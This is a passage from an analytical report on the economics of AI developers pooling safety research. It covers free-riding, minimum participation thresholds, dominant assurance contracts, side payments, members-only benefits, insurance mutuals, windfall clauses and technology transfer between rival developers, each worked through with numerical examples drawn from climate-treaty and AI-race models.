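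A threshold of four has the same weakness, because the remaining three would still gain 0.2 each by going ahead. A threshold of three holds, because two developers going ahead alone would lose 0.2 each, but a pool of three was already stable without a threshold. The rule therefore helps only if the signatories can commit not to renegotiate.

Companies can make such commitments more easily than states can. The FAO text observes that no third party can enforce a treaty, whereas firms can sign contracts that national courts will enforce. A court can make a signatory pay what it promised, but it has no obvious reason to stop four companies from signing a new contract after the old one lapses. To prevent that, the companies would have to commit themselves beforehand. Each could deposit a little more than 0.6 with a trustee and forfeit it to a charity if it joined a smaller pool. The charity would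 then have a reason to object if the four tried to cancel the penalty.

A deadline might also work. If the research is useful only before the developers train their next models, renegotiating leaves them less time to use it. But a deadline is less reliable, because the four could prepare the second contract while they waited for the fifth developer's answer.

### When a rival's use is costly

In the running example so far, a developer loses nothing when its rivals use the pool's results. Suppose instead that each rival's use of a unit costs a developer 0.03 in lost sales. With four rivals, the net value of a unit to each developer falls from 0.4 to 0.28. Three members would then get only 0.84 together from a unit that costs 1, so a group needs at least four members to gain from funding it.

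| Loss from each rival's use | Net value of a unit to each developer | Stable size | Member's gain | Total gain | Total if all five paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 3 | 0.20 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.28 | 4 | 0.12 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 0.04 | 0.24 | 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

As in Barrett's simulations, rivalry makes the stable pool larger and less valuable. At a loss of 0.04, a threshold of five becomes credible because four developers would stop if the fifth refused, but by then most of the gain from cooperating has disappeared. Above 0.05, the research isn't worth its cost even to all five.

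The calculation assumes that members publish everything. If they share results only among themselves, they may not want others to join. In an example by Carraro and Siniscalco, joint research gives members a competitive advantage that shrinks as more countries share it. The members then keep out some countries that want to join, while other countries prefer to free-ride.

### Thresholds that the parties choose themselves

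Parties that would like to free-ride may still agree to a rule designed to stop them. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) study this in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, using a three-stage game. Countries first set the minimum number of members, then decide whether to sign, and then choose their policies. In equilibrium, some countries form a coalition sustained by the minimum, and the rest stay outside. Even countries that never intend to sign may support the rule.

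The running example shows why, assuming the parties will respect whatever threshold they set. A developer that is sure it will stay outside gets 1.2 with a pool of three and 1.6 with a pool of four. It will vote for a threshold of four, which makes the others contribute more, but not for a threshold of five, under which it would have to join and would get 1.0.

A developer votes differently if it doesn't know whether it will end up outside the pool. If chance decides who joins, its average gain is 0.6 with a threshold of three, 0.8 with four and 1.0 with five, so it prefers five. This fits the theoretical result in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), where players vote for the efficient threshold and a coalition of that size then forms. It would therefore be sensible for developers to agree on a threshold before any of them has settled on staying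 outside.

The parties may also differ in what they gain and pay. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2015) finds that requiring full participation would be efficient, but that countries that differ can settle on other rules. *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) mentions a more modest use of thresholds, to stop members from leaving one by one until only the small stable coalition remains. All of this assumes that the members would really abandon the agreement if too few joined.

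### Agreements about a breakthrough technology

A pool might avoid some of these problems by aiming at one specific breakthrough, such as a method that reliably stops models from deceiving their users. Barrett asked the equivalent question about climate policy in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006). According to Hoel and de Zeeuw, he concluded that a treaty on breakthrough technologies generally does no better than one on emissions.

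In Barrett's model, getting countries to adopt the technology is a bigger obstacle than funding the research. The breakthrough requires a fixed sum, and if the expected benefit is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which countries raise exactly that amount, because the project would fail if any of them gave less. But each country must also pay to adopt the technology, and adoption costs it more than it gains from its own use, so each has an incentive to free-ride on adoption by others.

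The running example can also describe adoption. Applying a safety method to its own models now costs a developer 1, and each of the five developers gains 0.4 when one more applies it. The arithmetic is unchanged, so three developers apply the method and two leave their models unprotected.

Barrett made an exception for technologies with increasing returns, which become more useful to each adopter as others adopt them. A common format for reporting AI accidents might be such a technology, since developers can learn more easily from each other's reports when they share a format. Suppose an adopter also gains 0.25 for each other adopter. A developer would then lose 0.1 by adopting if two others had, but gain 0.15 if three had, so once four have adopted, none wants to leave. A membership threshold of four would get adoption to that point without relying on a threat that members might not carry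 out.

Hoel and de Zeeuw find another exception in a model where more research makes the technology cheaper to adopt. Their example has 20 countries, and each gains 1 whenever any country adopts. The adoption cost is 225 divided by total research spending.

| Outcome | Research spending | Gain per country |
|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 67 | 13.29 |
| No coalition, but all invest | 225 | 7.75 |
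| Coalition of 16 | 60 | 8.5 for members, 16 for outsiders |

Without a coalition, the countries can still reach an equilibrium in which they spend 225 on research, far more than they would under full cooperation. That spending lowers the cost of adoption to 1, at which point every country chooses to adopt. A coalition of 16 spends less and leaves its members slightly better off.

A moderately good alternative to a pool can make the pool more stable, because the members may then prefer to disband if one of them leaves. If one of the coalition's 16 members left, the other 15 would get only 7.25 each by carrying on, so they would disband and return to the outcome worth 7.75. The leaver would then get 7.75 instead of 8.5. In the running example, by contrast, the developers get nothing if the pool fails, so four of them would carry on without the fifth. If a government were ready to impose a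 compulsory scheme worth 0.7 to each developer, the four would prefer it to the 0.6 they could get on their own. The threshold of five would then be credible, and all five would sign to get 1.0.

There are two important conditions. Countries must stay in the coalition after the research is done; otherwise each would leave before paying to adopt. They must also expect everyone to invest if there is no coalition, although it is also an equilibrium for nobody to invest. Where no equilibrium with universal adoption exists, Hoel and de Zeeuw get the familiar result. With the same cost figures, that would be a coalition of ten whose members gain 0.51 each while outsiders gain 10.

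Putting research and adoption into one agreement can also be a mistake. Barrett (2010) considers a combined treaty that requires its members both to remove carbon dioxide from the air and to cut emissions until the last tonne cut costs as much as a tonne removed. In one simulation, separate treaties attract 80 countries for removal and three for emissions cuts, with total payoffs of 26,938. Under the combined treaty, the 80 would have to cut emissions so deeply that members would leave, and only the three-country emissions treaty would survive, with a total payoff of 10,538. The combined treaty does work when there is enough removal capacity. A pool that obliges its funders to apply every method it discovers may lose members in the same way, and could do better with one agreement to pay for research and another to apply it.

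*Climate Change and Breakthrough Technologies* (2016) instead has one group of countries own the technology and sell it to another, so users have to pay. This approach doesn't help if the pool publishes its results.

### Counting members or computing power

With five identical developers, it makes no difference whether a threshold counts members or computing power. Real developers differ a great deal in size, so suppose one has half the group's computing power and the other four have an eighth each.

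The four small developers can meet a threshold of four members without the largest developer. The pool would then start with half of the group's computing power, and the largest developer could use the results without contributing. The small developers can't meet a threshold of 60% of computing power on their own, since they have only 50% between them. But the largest developer needs just one of them to reach 62.5%, so each can leave joining to another. Every small developer is needed only if the threshold exceeds 87.5%, which means requiring all five developers to join.

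A share threshold gives the largest developer a veto, which it could use to demand better terms. A high headcount threshold gives small parties the same power. *Minimum Participation Rules in International Environmental Agreements* (2016), a survey of delegates to climate negotiations, found that small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large minimum memberships.

The better measure depends on what the agreement is for. If members are to pay for research, computing power is a rough guide to what they can afford. If they are to apply safety methods, the threshold should count the developers whose models could do serious damage, because applying those methods is closer to a weakest-link good. A pool could require a minimum of both.

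Organisers can meet a threshold based on the number of members by signing up small companies that contribute almost nothing. If the threshold is instead based on members' share of computing power, outsiders can't easily check how much each company has, and the shares change whenever somebody opens a large data centre. Members would have to use the shares as of a stated date, or the pool could fall below its threshold because a non-member had grown.

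### Assurance contracts

An outside party can also set a threshold by offering the developers a contract. In an assurance contract, each signatory promises to pay only if enough others sign. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, gives the example of a town that must build a dike against a flood. A townsman may refuse to help because he expects the others to build the dike without him, which is free-riding. He may also refuse because he expects too few helpers, so his effort would be wasted. Tabarrok observes that even people who would never knowingly free-ride can fail to build the dike because they have no assurance that enough others will help.

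An assurance contract removes the fear of wasted effort, because nobody has to start work until enough people have signed. If it requires everyone to sign, it removes free-riding too. But it is still an equilibrium for everyone to refuse, and a small inconvenience in signing, such as the walk to the town hall, makes refusing the better choice for anyone who expects others to refuse.

Tabarrok's dominant assurance contract adds a payment to signatories if the contract fails. An entrepreneur offers the contract to $N$ parties and sets three terms: the number of acceptances required ($K$), the price each signatory pays if it succeeds ($S$), and the payment each signatory receives if it fails ($F$). The public good is worth $V$ to each party and costs the entrepreneur $C$ in total.

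| | Fewer than $K$ accept | $K$ or more accept |
|---|---|---|
| A party that accepts gets | $F$ | $V - S$ |
| A party that refuses gets | 0 | $V$ |

If $K$ equals $N$, any refusal makes the contract fail, so a party that refuses always gets 0. A party that accepts gets either $F$ or $V - S$, both positive. Accepting is therefore better whatever the others do, which makes it a dominant strategy. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who values a good at $100. He pays $80 towards it if the contract succeeds and collects the bonus if it doesn't.

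For the five developers, the good is five units of research, which cost 5 in total and together are worth 2.0 to each developer. An entrepreneur could offer a contract that takes effect only if all five sign, charging each developer 1.2 if it does and paying each signer 0.1 if it doesn't. A developer that signs gains 0.8 if everyone else signs and 0.1 if somebody refuses. If all five sign, the entrepreneur collects 6, spends 5 and keeps 1. A monopolist could charge almost 2.0 and keep nearly all the net benefit, but Tabarrok expects competition between entrepreneurs to bring the price down to cost, which here is 1.0 per developer.

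Even with the bonus, a developer will refuse the first contract if it expects the others to be offered a second. If one developer refuses, the entrepreneur owes the other four 0.1 each, but can then offer them a contract for four units at the same price of 1.2. Four units are worth 1.6 to each of them, so they gain by accepting, and the developer that refused gets 1.6 without paying. Tabarrok's game ends after one offer, and he leaves further rounds to later work.

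The bonus is more useful at the threshold of three, which was already credible but carried the danger that nobody would sign. A developer that expects the contract to fail now wants to sign to collect the bonus, so universal refusal is no longer an equilibrium. As long as the price is below 1.2, the value of three units to each developer, exactly three developers sign in every equilibrium where developers don't choose at random. The contract still doesn't determine which two stay outside.

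Tabarrok also drops the assumption that the entrepreneur knows what the good is worth to each party. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and ignoring the cost of the good, the most profitable contract for five parties requires three acceptances and succeeds only half the time. Success is more likely when valuations are close together. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, objects that when valuations are uncertain, the profit grows only with the square root of the number of people. That is a serious problem for anyone raising money from a crowd, but with five developers the difficulty is finding out what safety research is worth to each of them. They have good reason to understate its value if the price depends on their answer.

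In theory, the contract always succeeds when valuations are known, so the entrepreneur never pays the bonus. The Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk by Tabarrok, reports that in practice the bonus falls due about a third of the time. However, Tabarrok reports in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that the mechanism works in laboratory tests. A charity that wanted a safety pool could offer the bonus without seeking a profit. In the five-signature contract above, it would owe at most 0.4 in bonuses, compared with a possible gain of 5.0 for the developers.

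## Side payments, matching funds and benefits reserved for members

If a fourth developer joined the stable pool, the three already in it would each go from 0.2 to 0.6, a combined gain of 1.2, while the newcomer would drop from 1.2 to 0.6. The three could cover its loss with a side payment, which is money or something equivalent that a party receives for joining or staying in an agreement. Any payment between 0.6 and 1.2 would leave all four better off.

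### Why buying in a fourth member fails

Suppose each of the three pays 0.3. The newcomer ends up with 1.5 and the payers with 0.3 each. But if one payer leaves, the remaining three developers still have a pool worth running, and the leaver gets 1.2 as an outsider.

No other division of the money would keep the pool of four together either. Each member could get 1.2 by leaving on its own, so the four need at least 4.8 in total to stay, but the pool earns only 2.4. A pool of five earns 5.0, but its members could get 1.6 each by leaving, or 8.0 in total. Payments between identical developers can't stabilize an unstable pool, because every member would do better outside it and so none has a surplus to give the others.

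Payments work better between unequal developers. In the earlier example, a large developer receives 1.2 from each unit of research, while its four rivals receive 0.2 each. A small developer loses 0.8 by paying for a unit. The large one can offer it slightly more than 0.8 to do so and still gain almost 0.4. It can make the same deal with all four rivals, and it has no reason to stop, because each payment buys research that it wants anyway. This arrangement looks more like a company commissioning work from its rivals than a pool, and it becomes riskier if a rival could spend the money on catching up.

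### Members that commit first

Carraro and Siniscalco's 1993 paper on environmental treaties shows that payments out of the members' own gains can enlarge a coalition, even to include every country, but only with some form of commitment. In the running example, suppose three developers commit to staying in the pool whatever the others do. Each of the other two would get 1.6 by staying out while the other joined, but only 1.0 as a member of the full pool, so the committed members must pay each of them 0.6 to join.

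| | Gain in a pool of three | Gain in the full pool before payments | Payment | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each committed developer | 0.2 | 1.0 | pays 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Each recruited developer | 1.2 | 1.0 | receives 0.6 | 1.6 |

Everyone ends up 0.4 better off than with a pool of three. Two committed developers could barely afford to recruit the other three, but they would keep only 0.1 each, less than they would get in the stable pool.

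The remaining problem is who commits, since a committed developer gets 0.6 and a recruited one gets 1.6, so each would rather wait for an offer. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, assign the role to countries that care more about the environment. They work out when those countries can pay the others enough to form a stable coalition that limits emissions to the level best for the world as a whole. A developer with a strong public commitment to safety might play the same part, though its investors might object if they noticed that its rivals were gaining more from the arrangement.

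In *Modesty pays*, Finus (2004) criticizes this line of research. He argues that cooperation will, almost trivially, be more successful if some countries cooperate regardless of their incentive to free-ride. Such a commitment also doesn't fit the idea of a self-enforcing agreement, as Carraro and Siniscalco themselves pointed out. This objection has less force for companies, which can sign contracts that a court will enforce. But a court can't make a developer sign, so the contest over who commits would take place before the contract is signed.

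Countries may also fail to pay what they promised. Finus notes that only some modern treaties provide for transfers, and that countries have fallen far behind on their payments under two of them, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the Convention on Biological Diversity.

### Matching funds from outside

A charity or a government can make contributing worthwhile for developers without asking any of them to commit. If an outside funder covers 60% of the cost of a unit of research, the developer pays 0.4 and breaks even. If the funder covers slightly more, the developer gains by contributing, regardless of what the others do. A 60% subsidy is equivalent to a matching offer in which the funder adds 1.5 for every 1 that a developer spends. Five units then cost the funder 3.0 and the developers 2.0 in total, and each developer gains 1.6.

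A smaller subsidy can reduce the amount of research. Suppose the funder covers 40%, so that a unit costs a developer 0.6. Two developers can now run a pool at a profit, since each unit is worth 0.8 to them together. Any member of a three-developer pool can therefore leave, knowing that the other two will continue, and get 0.8 outside instead of 0.6 inside. The stable pool shrinks from three developers to two, so the funder spends 0.8 and there is one unit less research than before the subsidy.

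Even the 60% match partly pays for research that would have happened anyway. If a pool of three units already exists, the funder spends 3.0 to add two units, while the same money spent directly would have added three. Matching compares better with direct spending if developers cut their own spending when a charity gives more, as they do in the model by Bergstrom, Blume and Varian. It also compares better if no pool exists, because the match then produces five units and direct spending produces three.

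The funder can get more for its money by paying for extra research on condition that all five developers contribute. Suppose it offers 1.5 extra units and withdraws the offer if anyone leaves. A developer that leaves the full pool loses research worth 0.6 to it, which cancels its gain from leaving. This costs 1.5 instead of 3.0 because all five developers can use the same unit of research, but only one can keep a given dollar. The threat to withdraw is the weak point, because a charity that exists to support safety research would be tempted to fund it anyway. It might do better to name in advance an unrelated cause that would get the money if a developer leaves.

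### Benefits that only members receive

A members-only benefit can also make up the missing 0.6. If it is worth at least 0.6 to each member after subtracting what they pay for it, a member of the full pool gets at least 1.6 and no longer gains by leaving. Collecting 0.6 from each member and returning it as computing power would therefore not reduce the incentive to leave.

The research pool therefore needs something that costs each party less when several share it. James Buchanan's 1965 article *An Economic Theory of Clubs* covers these "club goods", such as a shared swimming pool. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but adds to the crowding, and the club is at its best size when these two effects balance.

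Suppose five developers share a secure testing facility that costs 2.0 to run and is worth 1.0 to each. Each pays 0.4 for a net gain of 0.6, which is just enough to keep every member in the pool. This works only if a developer that leaves can't get the same service elsewhere. If a commercial testing company sold it for 0.4, a developer could leave the pool, buy testing there and still use the pool's published research for free.

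Carraro and Siniscalco applied the idea to treaties, and *International Environmental Negotiations* includes their chapter on research cooperation and the stability of environmental agreements. The approach links an agreement on a public good, such as lower emissions, to an agreement on joint research whose results only the signatories receive. A country that stops cutting its emissions also loses access to the research. Excluding a country from the research does not directly harm the climate, because the research is a separate good, but in a safety pool the research is itself what members want everyone to use.

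### Withholding the safety results

Let $w$ be the share of the research's value that outsiders cannot use. A member of a pool of $k$ developers has no reason to leave, provided that the others would carry on without it, if

$$0.4k - 1 \geq 0.4(k-1)(1-w)$$

The left side is what a member gets inside the pool, and the right side is what it would get outside. For the full pool, $w$ must be at least three eighths. For a pool of four, it must be at least half, because four members produce less research and an outsider has less to lose. A pool that starts with three members and is meant to grow must therefore withhold at least half.

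One way to reserve benefits for members is to delay releasing results to outsiders. If a result is equally useful in every month for two years, a nine-month delay withholds three eighths of its value from outsiders, and a one-year delay withholds half. But a year is a long time to keep a working safety method from a company whose models are already in use.

If the threat of exclusion persuades every developer to join, they all get the research. But a developer may stay out, for example because its government forbids it to join or because it doubts the research is any good. Without the research, its users are less safe, and perhaps everyone else is too.

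Excluding a developer may also hurt the members. Suppose each of four members expects to lose 0.1 from accidents at the excluded developer, and could avoid the loss by sending it the results. They will be tempted to do so, particularly after a near miss. The outsider can foresee this, so the threat of exclusion gives it much less reason to join. The threat becomes less credible as the danger that the outsider poses to members without the research increases.

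### Reserving other things

A pool can publish its safety results and reserve other benefits whose loss is less dangerous.

| Reserved benefit | Developers most likely to want it | What an outsider loses |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety work | Those short of processors | Research it might have done |
| Access to members' models | Those without a leading model | The chance to test methods on stronger models |
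| Early notice of flaws | All | Protection until the general release |
| Help with applying methods | Those with small safety teams | Time, or the method itself if its staff can't apply it |
| Commercial by-products | All | Money |

Computing power is easy to withhold, but it is rival, so providing it usually costs the pool about as much as it is worth to the member. It also appeals least to the largest developers, whose contributions the pool most needs. Early notice costs the pool almost nothing. A week's notice exposes outsiders only briefly, but it is unlikely to be worth the 0.6 needed to keep a member from leaving.

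Reserving technical help for members is an intermediate case. An outsider with capable staff can still read the paper and apply the method. But a developer with a weak safety team loses the most by going without help, and is also the most likely to apply the method badly.

Commercial by-products are the safest thing to reserve for members. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggest this for an AI Safety Project, a joint laboratory modelled on CERN and the fusion project ITER. The laboratory would publish its safety findings for anyone to use. As an incentive to join, members would collectively own its other commercially valuable innovations or license them at low prices. Whether this would be enough depends on the commercial value of what a safety laboratory produces. The research most likely to yield profitable by-products also makes models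 more capable, and developers are least willing to share that kind of research.

### A joint laboratory as an inducement

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals and lists a joint research initiative among the inducements to sign. Some of these proposals would also give the joint laboratory a monopoly. The Joint AI Safety Laboratory, for example, would be the only place where anyone could develop models trained with more than $10^{23}$ computing operations, a level that leading developers passed years ago. States would have a powerful reason to join, because membership would be the only way to take part in advanced AI, but they would first have to close down most of the present industry.

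Ho and colleagues describe a more modest laboratory that would leave developers in business. It would have its own engineers and computing power, get access to leading models by agreement with developers, and recruit experts who might not otherwise work on safety. Unlike CERN, it need not be an intergovernmental body.

The main difficulty is giving researchers access to models. Researchers with enough access to do useful work could copy a model's files, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to rebuild it. Any of these would hurt the developer commercially and could spread a dangerous technology. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting membership, dividing up sensitive information and matching access to the task. Researchers who design tests or look for ways to make a model misbehave can often work by sending it queries. Interpretability research requires the model's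 files, but may not require the latest model.

These measures reduce the risk but make the laboratory less attractive. A developer without a leading model would join to study other developers' models, while the developers that own those models would take on most of the security risk in return for research they could read anyway. The incentive to join is therefore weakest for the developers whose cooperation matters most. Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar imbalance in proposals to share the benefits of AI, which mainly attract states that are not at the forefront, though leading states might also join to increase their share of the world market.

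A joint laboratory could also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful. Working at a developer gives researchers close contact with new models, which helps them understand what they are trying to make safe, and the developer needs safety expertise in-house. Ho and colleagues propose that developers' researchers hold joint appointments, but leave open whether such a laboratory would be the best way to pursue safety research.

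### Penalties on outsiders

William Nordhaus's 2015 article *Climate Clubs* proposes penalizing non-members instead of rewarding members. Countries in the club agree on a minimum price for carbon and charge a uniform tariff on imports from countries outside it. In Nordhaus's simulations, coalitions without a penalty are stable only if they cut emissions very little, but a small tariff can hold together a large coalition that cuts them a great deal.

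In the running example, a penalty of 0.6 on each outsider has the same effect as a benefit of 0.6 for each member. The penalty has two advantages. Members give up nothing for it if everyone joins, and a developer that stays out can still use the safety research. But imposing a penalty usually hurts the members too, as a tariff raises prices at home, which makes the threat less convincing.

Developers can't levy tariffs, and they would probably face an antitrust case if they jointly refused to deal with a rival, so trade penalties need government backing. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal under which an international organisation would certify states that meet its AI safety standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. They cite research that found treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.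 A state with a large domestic market and its own chips would have less to fear from the restrictions. If the United States and China both adopted the scheme, most other states would have little choice but to join.

### Compulsory contributions through insurance

A government can also make developers contribute. If it charges each of the five developers a fifth of the cost of every unit of research, each pays 0.2 per unit and receives a benefit of 0.4, so all five would vote for research that none of them would fund alone. The government still has to decide how much research to pay for and who should do it, and it probably knows less about the subject than the developers do.

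The insurance proposal in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* would leave those decisions to the industry. Cristian Trout, who wrote the paper, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that did not fund the research. He recommends a law requiring a few leading developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes. The law would forbid captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because self-insurance would not make a developer more likely to pay for research that others can use.

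Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that few would offer cover much above $500 million. The developers would then have a strong reason to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its customers. If they couldn't agree on one, the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover jointly, at a higher price and probably with less spending on prevention.

A mutual would have its own motive for research, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims. As the only insurer in its market, it would keep most of the benefit, whereas an insurer with competitors can pay to make a customer safer and then lose that customer to a rival. Unlike a voluntary pool, the mutual would also have to take harm to third parties into account, to the extent that the law makes developers liable for it.

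The best precedent is nuclear insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on certain compulsory cover, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its premiums partly on what the inspectors find. This is good evidence that a monopoly insurer will supervise its customers closely, but weaker evidence that it will pay for new science. Trout does not expect insurers to fund speculative new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products. He thinks they would support work on controlling untrustworthy AI agents and testing for dangerous capabilities.

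The result also depends on how the law assigns liability. Under a negligence rule, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. Research that raises the usual standard then makes it easier to find the insurer's other customers negligent, so a monopoly insurer may prefer not to fund it. Strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, removes this reason not to fund the research. Under either rule, developers beyond the reach of national law could still free-ride on whatever the mutual published.

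### A promise to share future profits

A developer may find it easier to promise money that it doesn't yet have. Under a windfall clause, developers commit themselves to giving a large share of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, ask when developers would want to sign one. In their model, developers race to build an AI system that transforms society. Each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that no disaster follows if it wins, and more safety makes it slower. When the developers know one another's capabilities, the winner's level of safety is

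$$s = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. Here $\Delta$ is the leader's advantage over the second developer. The enmity $e$ measures how bad a developer considers a rival's victory, from 0, as good as its own, to 1, as bad as a disaster.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is only 0.4. A windfall clause reduces the effective enmity because the losers get some satisfaction from the winner's donations. Suppose the developers rate a donation 40% as bad as a disaster, so they mildly prefer it to a rival keeping the money. If they pledge to donate about 71% of the prize, safety rises to 1. The leader gives away most of the prize, but its expected payoff still rises from 0.40 to 0.71 because a disaster would have destroyed the prize. The second developer's payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.57.

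Bova and colleagues find that developers gain by signing under a wide range of assumptions, and more often when the race is more dangerous. They assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. This has the same weakness as the threshold of five, because if one developer refused, the others might go ahead without it.

The winner might also break its promise, since a company that rich could be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Developers might withdraw once they learned who was ahead, though in the model they rarely want to. The leader would still like to weaken a strong clause.

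The clause pays out too late to fund a research pool, because developers need the safety research before anyone has built the technology and grown rich from it. It would help a pool mainly by making the race less intense, so that developers had less to lose by spending time on safety.

### A fee on deals between developers

Kapelko (2026) proposes in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* to raise the money earlier, from deals that developers make for commercial reasons. An intermediary would pair developers that could usefully share computing power, data or discoveries about model design. It would charge a fee on each deal and spend the money on alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A Pigouvian tax is a charge equal to the harm an activity does to others. Here, the harm is that a deal speeds up AI development and leaves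 less time to make it safe.

Suppose a deal is worth 10 to two developers together, but arranging it themselves would cost 12, mostly for finding suitable assets to share, negotiating and checking that both sides keep their word. If an intermediary arranges it for a fee of 4, each developer gains 3. Once they know each other, they could deal directly and save 2 each in fees, but the intermediary would then exclude them from later deals worth 3 to each of them. With one deal a year, exclusion deters them as long as they value next year's deal at more than 40% of this year's. Access to the deals is the members-only benefit, so no developer has to withhold a safety result.

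The scheme fails if too much of the funded research also makes AI more capable. Kapelko writes the fund's effects as

$$\dot{\lambda} = \alpha(1-\rho)rM, \qquad \mu = \mu_0 + \kappa\rho rM$$

where $M$ is the number of deals per unit of time and $r$ is the fee. The rate at which safety research makes progress is $\lambda$, and $\dot{\lambda}$ is how fast that rate rises. The growth rate of the developers' technology is $\mu$, which would be $\mu_0$ without the fund. The fraction $\rho$ measures how closely the funded work is tied to general capabilities, and $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ convert money into progress of each kind.

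If $\rho$ is low enough and there are enough deals, safety research catches up before the developers have an incentive to release systems they expect to do more harm than good. Above a critical value of $\rho$, no number of deals is enough. In a stricter version of the model, making a very large number of deals is counterproductive if there is any leakage. Kapelko would therefore fund only projects whose measured link to capabilities is below a set limit, but acknowledges that researchers have no agreed way to apply such a test to interpretability.

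The size of the fee is at least as serious a problem. It should equal the expected harm from the deal, which grows with the damage a catastrophe would do. But developers will make a deal only if it is worth more to them than the fee. If the possible damage is very large compared with the value of the companies, the correct fee stops the deals and the fund receives nothing. A lower fee would raise money by encouraging deals that do more harm than the fee covers. Kapelko assumes that the gains to large developers comfortably exceed any reasonable fee, but concedes that there is no standard way to estimate the damage.

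## Technology transfer between rivals in formal models

A developer with a technological lead can offer its rivals knowledge, tools or access instead of money, either as a benefit of joining an agreement or in return for restraint. This is called technology transfer. Side payments can't hold together a pool of identical developers, but in models of races, the party ahead (the leader) and the party behind (the laggard) want different things from each other, so both may gain from a trade.

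### Knowledge in return for restraint

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states renounced nuclear weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, models a similar trade between two states.

Each state has a stock of AI knowledge, which may come from its own laboratories or from companies under its influence. One state starts at least one unit ahead. The same steps then repeat in every period:

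1. Each state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1.
2. A state that does research has a fixed probability of making a discovery, which adds one unit to its knowledge. It may also cause a failure, such as an accident with a new system, that hurts both states.
3. A discovery that goes beyond what either state knew may turn out to be transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Neither state knows in advance how much knowledge this takes. The winner receives a benefit in every later period, and the loser bears a cost.
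4. If the race continues, the state with more knowledge can hand over any part of its surplus.

Ordinary knowledge is valuable too. If the leader has $A_1$ units, the laggard has $A_2$, and each unit is worth $v$ per period, their benefits are

$$\text{leader: } v\left(A_1 - \frac{A_2}{2}\right) \qquad \text{laggard: } \frac{v A_2}{2}$$

When the leader has five units, the laggard has three, and $v$ equals 1, the leader receives 3.5 and the laggard 1.5. If the leader hands over one unit, it receives 3 and the laggard 2. The leader loses exactly what the laggard gains, so any joint gain has to come from avoiding the race.

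In the cooperative equilibrium, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one unit of older knowledge, which keeps the gap between them constant. The leader keeps the last discovery, transformative AI, for itself. If the leader fails to share after a discovery, or the laggard does any research, both return to racing permanently.

The leader is then certain to finish first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. The expected number of failures per period halves, because only one state does research and it hands over only what it has already tested.

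### Why money works less well

Suppose the leader pays the laggard in money instead of technology. The laggard does no research and receives no knowledge, so every discovery by the leader widens the gap. As the gap grows, the leader has less to fear from a race and will pay less to prevent one.

If the laggard would give up without being paid once it was five units behind, the leader could stop paying at that point. At a gap of four, the laggard expects both the payments and its chance of winning to end soon, so it resumes research while it still can. The leader expects this and stops paying at a gap of three. By the same reasoning, the deal fails at every smaller gap, so the two never agree to it.

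This unravelling happens only if discoveries come quickly. If they are rare, a gap of four may last so long that the laggard is content to collect the payments. Stafford and Trager find that when ordinary discoveries are frequent but transformative AI is far off, sharing technology works and payments fail. In some other cases both work, and in some only payments do.

A lump sum also fails, because a state can take the money and continue its research. Companies could rule this out by contract, but antitrust law might well forbid a developer from paying a rival to stay out of a line of research.

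Shared knowledge avoids both problems because the laggard remains a competitive threat to the leader. A laggard that starts two units behind is still two units behind after ten transfers, and it could return to the race with the same chance of winning as at the start. The leader therefore has as much reason to make the tenth transfer as the first.

The leader could also let the laggard use its systems without explaining how they work. Stafford and Trager mention this option but don't analyse it. Such access would probably resemble a payment, because the laggard would learn little from it and the leader could cut it off once the laggard had fallen too far behind to matter.

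### How far behind the laggard must be

In one of the paper's examples, a state that does research makes a discovery in 40% of periods, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being transformative AI. A deal would therefore last 25 periods on average. Losing the race lowers a state's payoff by 4 per period, and winning raises it by 1.

| Gap in knowledge | Laggard | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
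| 1 | Prefers to race | Would share | Race |
| 2 | Accepts the deal | Shares | No race |
| 3 or more | Would accept the deal | Prefers to race | Race |

When the gap is one, the laggard won't give up its chance of overtaking because that chance is too good. The leader would rather keep its discoveries at a gap of three, since it is so likely to win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

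Lower stakes make a deal harder in this example. If the harm from losing is only 1 per period, the laggard would accept a deal at any gap, but the leader is no longer worried enough about losing to share. High stakes are one of the conditions under which the paper finds the Goldilocks effect.

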